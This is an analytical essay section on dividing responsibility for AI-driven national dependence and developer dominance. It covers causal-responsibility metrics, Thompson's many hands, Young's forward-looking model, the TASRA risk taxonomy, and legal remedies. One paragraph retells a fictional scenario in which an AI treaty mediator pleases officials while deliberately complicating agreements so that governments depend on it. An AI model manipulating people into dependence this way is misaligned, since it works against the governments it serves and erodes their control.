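*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) says that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people allocate responsibility. The original paper acknowledges that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The only voter in an election has degree 1, and so does each winning voter when the result is 100–99, although a voter in the second case could fairly say that many others share the responsibility.

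### Contributors of different sizes

Real developers differ greatly in size, which can be accounted for by giving each participant a weight, as Chockler and Halpern suggest. A participant's weighted degree of responsibility is its own weight, divided by that weight plus the smallest total weight of others that would have to change before its own choice could alter the outcome.

Suppose the seven developers have 100 units of compute between them, and the dominance persists while those still scaling have at least 40. The largest developer has 30 units and the others have 70. The largest becomes decisive once the others still scaling are down to 30 units, so developers with 40 units have to stop first. Its weighted degree of responsibility is 30 ÷ (40 + 30), or 43 per cent.

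| Developer's compute | Degree, counting developers | Degree, weighted by compute | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 units | 25% | 43% | 36% |
| 20 units | 25% | 29% | 19% |
| 10 units (each of five) | 25% | 14% | 9% |
| Sum for all seven | 175% | 143% | 100% |

If every developer counts equally, the largest looks no more responsible than the smallest. Responsibility could be weighted by compute instead, but other weights are possible, and a lawyer for the largest developer would propose one. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that Shapley shares may put most of the blame on whoever contributes most to a joint task. For example, the developer with the most compute might also have done the most to keep its foreign customers supplied.

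### What each actor believed, and what it could have done

These measures don't account for what people knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is an actor's expected degree of responsibility given its beliefs before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none knows which. The one with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thought himself equally likely to have it, all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

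Suppose that one of the seven developers thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that all the others will keep scaling, a 30 per cent chance that only three will, and a 20 per cent chance that only two will. Including itself, seven, four or three developers would then be scaling, so its degree of blame is

0.5 × 1/5 + 0.3 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.45

A developer certain that everyone else would continue has a degree of blame of only 0.2, and one that never imagined a link between scaling and dominance has a degree of 0. The second result is too lenient if the developer should have known about the link. Chockler and Halpern mention a doctor who has not read about a drug's side effects, whose blame is zero given his own beliefs but high given the beliefs a competent doctor would have had.

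When a group causes harm, every member can escape blame even if their beliefs are well founded. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if at least 10 of the fishermen overfish. Each correctly expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. An earlier definition based blame on how much each fisherman thought he could change the outcome. Under that definition, each has close to zero blame, although the group is plainly at fault.

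Friedenberg and Halpern start instead with what the group could have done together and how much that would have cost:

group blame = fall in the probability of the harm × (N − extra cost) ÷ N

N determines how heavily cost counts. The group's blame is low if the fishermen have no common language, because coordination is then very costly, and high if they could easily agree on fines. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among its members.

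Suppose a joint slowdown would cut the probability of lasting dominance from 90 to 30 per cent, at a cost of 40 when N is 100. The group's blame is then 0.6 × (1 − 40/100) = 0.36, or about 0.05 for each of seven similar developers. If an antitrust exemption reduced the cost to 10, the group's blame would rise to 0.54 and each developer's to about 0.08. So the developers would be harder to excuse for failing to slow down together if they had the legal permission to coordinate that Amodei has asked for.

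On this account, someone who acts well can still be partly to blame. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that all of them favour. A member who voted no has a degree of blame of 0.073, and one who voted yes but could have pressed the others has 0.022. Similarly, a company that pauses alone may also be expected to press its competitors and the government.

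Not everyone accepts that a group's responsibility can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a measurable share of each.

### Pooling control

Under a stricter test, an actor is responsible if it could have prevented the harm regardless of what the others did. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) illustrates this with three factories and three lakes. Each factory has to dump its waste into one of the two lakes beside it, and if two factories choose the same lake, the fish there die. When all three choose at once, no factory can guarantee that the fish survive, so none is ever responsible. If they choose in turn, the last factory can sometimes save the fish, but sometimes the harm is already unavoidable.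 If one company owns the last two factories, it can always prevent the harm, so it is responsible whenever the fish die.

None of the seven developers in the earlier example could end the dominance alone, so none is responsible by this standard. But a government with legal authority over five of them could end it by ordering all five to stop. That government would be responsible in this sense even if it had never considered whether to do so, and whether or not doing so would have been wise.

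Mohsen and Naumov would like at least two agents to be able to prevent each harm, so that one can make up for the other's failure. Others may prefer a single agent, so that everyone knows whom to blame. But *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when people decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully, responsibility cannot always be limited to one of them.

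### The problem of many hands

Moral responsibility requires more than causing an outcome. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

The political theorist Dennis Thompson thinks people give up on individual responsibility too early. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he examines the common excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If this excuses one person, it also excuses their replacement and every replacement after that, so nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it in the absence of any other action sufficient to produce that outcome. By this test, a ministry that signs a contract with a foreign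 supplier can't excuse itself by pointing to the other ministries.

He also recommends describing outcomes more precisely. It may be impossible to say who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but it may be easier to find out who skipped the safety checks. Likewise, nobody is individually responsible for AI hegemony, but someone approved the British chatbot's selection criteria, which did not cover who controls the model.

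When officials say they had no choice, as they often do, Thompson takes this to mean that they did not choose the alternatives they had. American regulators may have had to permit deep-water drilling, but they could have insisted on stronger safety measures. A minister in a country without its own frontier model may have to use a foreign one, but can still ask for a tested replacement.

Thompson admits that under this approach, even if investigators found everyone who made a mistake and judged each of them fairly, the individual faults might add up to much less than the harm. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) reply that claims of such shortfalls are "too quick" and arise mainly from the method of analysis.

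Thompson's own solution is to give someone the job of monitoring how an organisation makes decisions and correcting its faults, so that if that person neglects the job, people will know whom to blame for future failures. This is easier inside a single organisation than across all the companies and governments that contribute to AI hegemony, because nobody has the authority to appoint such a person for all of them. A government could still appoint one for its own purchases of AI.

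### Responsibility gaps and learning machines

In writing on AI, "responsibility gap" often refers to something narrower. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the makers and operators of machines that learn cannot, in principle, predict what the machines will do, and so cannot fairly be held responsible for it. In his view, society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

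Most of the decisions behind AI hegemony do not involve this gap. The people who sign the contracts, build the data centres and issue the export orders can predict fairly well what each of these will do. The gap matters more for a model's political slant, which its developer may not notice until outsiders test for it. Once those outsiders publish their results, the developer can no longer claim that the slant was unpredictable.

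### Young's forward-looking responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young proposed a different idea of responsibility for harms that arise from many people's ordinary behaviour. She developed it in a 2006 essay on global justice and in *Responsibility for Justice*, published posthumously in 2011. Her main example was the clothing industry. Shoppers look for low prices, brands look for cheap suppliers, and factory owners cut costs to win orders. Together they keep garment workers in miserable conditions.

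Young contrasted two models of responsibility. The liability model identifies the people at fault for past harm and separates them from everyone else. She wanted to keep it for particular wrongs, such as a factory owner locking the fire exits. Her social connection model applies to everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure. They share a responsibility to change it, which they can meet only by acting together. Having this responsibility does not mean they are guilty of anything.

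Some people should do more than others. Young suggested four considerations:

- *Power.* Those with more influence over the process should do more to change it. In AI, this points first to the US government and the leading developers.
- *Privilege.* Those who benefit from the arrangement can better afford to change their behaviour. These include the developers' shareholders and the countries that host their data centres.
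- *Interest.* Those who suffer from a structure have the strongest reason to change it and usually understand it best. Governments that depend on foreign models therefore have a responsibility too, even if they are also its victims.
- *Collective ability.* Groups that are already organised can act sooner. European ministries that buy software jointly could demand better terms together.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objected that nobody can have only a forward-looking responsibility. If people ought to act this year and don't, then by next year they have failed in a duty and seem to deserve blame. Young allowed criticism of people who do nothing, but thought that blame makes them defensive and harder to organise. Nussbaum's objection seems logically right, but Young may still be right about how to persuade people.

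Young's model also applies only to injustice, and depending on a foreign supplier is not unjust in itself. A country that freely chooses a foreign AI system and could realistically stop using it has no obvious complaint. Young's model fits better if the leader can impose terms that the country had no part in making and cannot refuse.

### Between diffused responsibility and wilful indifference

In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. They use a series of questions about the technology's creators to distinguish six types of risk. Critch also described the robust processes that continue when one participant drops out.

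| Question | Answer that stops the search | Type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | No | 2. "Bigger than expected" |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | No | 3. "Worse than expected" |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponisation |
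| | Yes | 6. State weaponisation |

One example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. In wilful indifference, the creators pursue profit, influence or some other goal and knowingly allow harm as a side effect.

AI hegemony as a whole belongs to the first type, because it has no unified group of creators. Individual actors can fall under other types. A company that knew its foreign customers might lose access overnight, and did nothing because the contracts were profitable, would fall under wilful indifference. So would the US government since July 2025, if its pursuit of dominance harms countries whose dependence it foresaw. A developer that sincerely expected its customers to benefit would fall under "worse than expected".

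One of Critch and Russell's fictional stories describes this third kind of dependence. Neighbouring governments use an AI mediator to negotiate treaties. It learns to please officials by settling their immediate disputes, while making the agreements so complicated that the governments need the mediator more and more. Nobody wanted this dependence, and no country can negotiate its way out alone.

The scheme therefore gives different answers for different actors and years. This is useful because some of the people who contributed to a diffuse outcome may still have been wilfully indifferent.

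### Whether "structural" excuses negligence

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that most of the risk of an AI catastrophe is structural, like climate change. He thinks the usual terms make it too easy to excuse the people responsible, because "misuse" suggests a villain and "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the catastrophe coming. He expects reckless and negligent use of AI by people who should know better, and some of them almost certainly will know better. In his view, good intentions don't excuse them, and neither does failing to predict exactly what went wrong.

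Others replied that "structural" can be a worse excuse than "accident". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote that "structural" sounds to him as if no person or organisation was in the wrong, whereas people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes added that the commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident had "accident" in its title and still assigned plenty of blame. Krueger called Shah's remark a good point, but worried that dropping "structural" would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

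Another commenter, Rob Bensinger, doubted that harsher words would help. He thought a researcher who heard of "recklessness risk" might not feel reckless at work and so conclude that the warning was for someone else. One writer of *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* took a middle position in a comment, saying that things go wrong through bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three together.

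What each actor could have foreseen and prevented matters more than which word we use. Incentives can explain why a careless choice was common, but it was still careless. Thompson's standard for negligence does not require an official to have foreseen the particular event, only that something of that kind was likely. Washington had restricted chip exports since 2022, so by 2025 a competent official could have foreseen that it might restrict AI models too.

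American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. A person is negligent under this formula if they failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the earlier example of a 180-day cut-off, a better substitute reduced the country's loss from 600 million to about 138 million, a difference of 462 million. If such a cut-off had a 5 per cent chance, the substitute was worth 0.05 × 462 million, or about 23 million. A government that could have bought the substitute for 5 million and did not was negligent under the formula.

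But this shows only that the government was negligent about its own losses. Its contract added very little to the dominance of American AI, and the government had no reason to think cancelling it would have changed world politics. So the objection holds for many particular decisions, but responsibility for the overall pattern is still spread over many actors.

### What the law covers

Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The rules do not generally require intention, so the absence of a plan would not protect the United States, but attribution and breach would be hard to establish.

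A private company's conduct normally isn't attributable to its home state, but it can be if the company exercises governmental authority or acts on the state's instructions or under its control. A developer that trains a larger model or signs up a foreign ministry usually does so for its own reasons. The June 2026 order was different because the Commerce Department is part of the US government.

That order may still have been lawful. States have no general duty to sell their technology to foreigners. In 1986 the International Court of Justice decided that an American trade embargo against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention. Trade treaties limit export restrictions but include exceptions for national security.

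The rules on state responsibility can deal with harm to which many states have contributed, as the International Court of Justice said in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. But while states have recognised obligations to prevent serious damage to the climate, they have no comparable obligation to prevent their companies from becoming indispensable abroad.

National courts can also handle several wrongdoers at once. Under joint and several liability, as Chockler and Halpern explain, a victim can recover the whole loss from whichever wrongdoer can pay. This rule solves the problem of dividing responsibility, but it applies only if someone has acted unlawfully.

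Competition law deals with economic power more directly, but being large is not an offence. European Union law prohibits abusing a dominant position, not holding one. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in 1966 that illegal monopolisation requires more than growth from "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". Dominance that arose from small early events, as in Brian Arthur's model of increasing returns, would be an example of historic accident.

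Developers that each decide to race because the others are racing do not break the law on joint conduct. American law requires an agreement, and European law requires an agreement or some other form of coordination. A joint slowdown is more likely to be illegal than a race, because developers would have to coordinate it.

Competition authorities also look at markets, not countries, so they have little reason to intervene if several American suppliers compete fiercely, even when foreign customers can't buy from anyone else.

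### Remedies that need no culprit

Regulators can act without proving that anyone did wrong. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 applies special duties to "gatekeepers", very large platforms identified mainly by their value or turnover and number of users. As adopted, the law covered cloud services and virtual assistants but had no separate category for AI models. The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to make it easier for customers to switch to a competitor.

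*Interoperability duties* like these shorten the time a customer needs to switch. If models had to use a common interface, a ministry could replace one with another without rewriting its software. *Shared access* improves the customer's alternatives. Several countries might run a public data centre together, or regulators might require a data centre's owner to rent capacity to everyone on fair terms, as many do with telephone networks. The table shows how both remedies would apply to the 180-day cut-off.

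| Remedy | Substitute starts after | Value it provides | Country's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 80% | 600 million |
| Interoperability | 5 days | 80% | 400 million |
| Shared access to better substitutes | 30 days | 95% | 375 million |
| Both | 5 days | 95% | 138 million |

The provider lost 180 million in this example, so only combining the two remedies leaves the country better placed than the provider. The figures still assume that the substitute stays available, and neither remedy can guarantee that if an American company supplies it.

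*Merger control* also addresses harm before it happens. Authorities in the European Union and the United States can block a purchase because it would probably reduce competition, even if neither company has done anything wrong. They cannot use this power against a company that grows by winning customers, and may find it hard to use against partnerships. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, and decided that neither qualified for a merger investigation.

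Blocking mergers keeps power divided among developers, but it can also make responsibility harder to assign. If one owner bought four of the seven developers in the earlier example, it could keep the dominance going whatever the other three did. Everyone would then know whom to hold responsible, but dependent countries would be in a weaker position.

None of these remedies detects when many separate decisions are adding up to dominance. Critch and Russell suggest that companies report how they use computing much as they report how they use money, and that one or more institutions watch for harmful patterns that no single company is responsible for preventing. Thompson would want such a body to be both independent and knowledgeable, but warns that these qualities conflict because people often get inside knowledge through friendships with insiders. The conflict would be acute in AI, where many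 of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that sell them.
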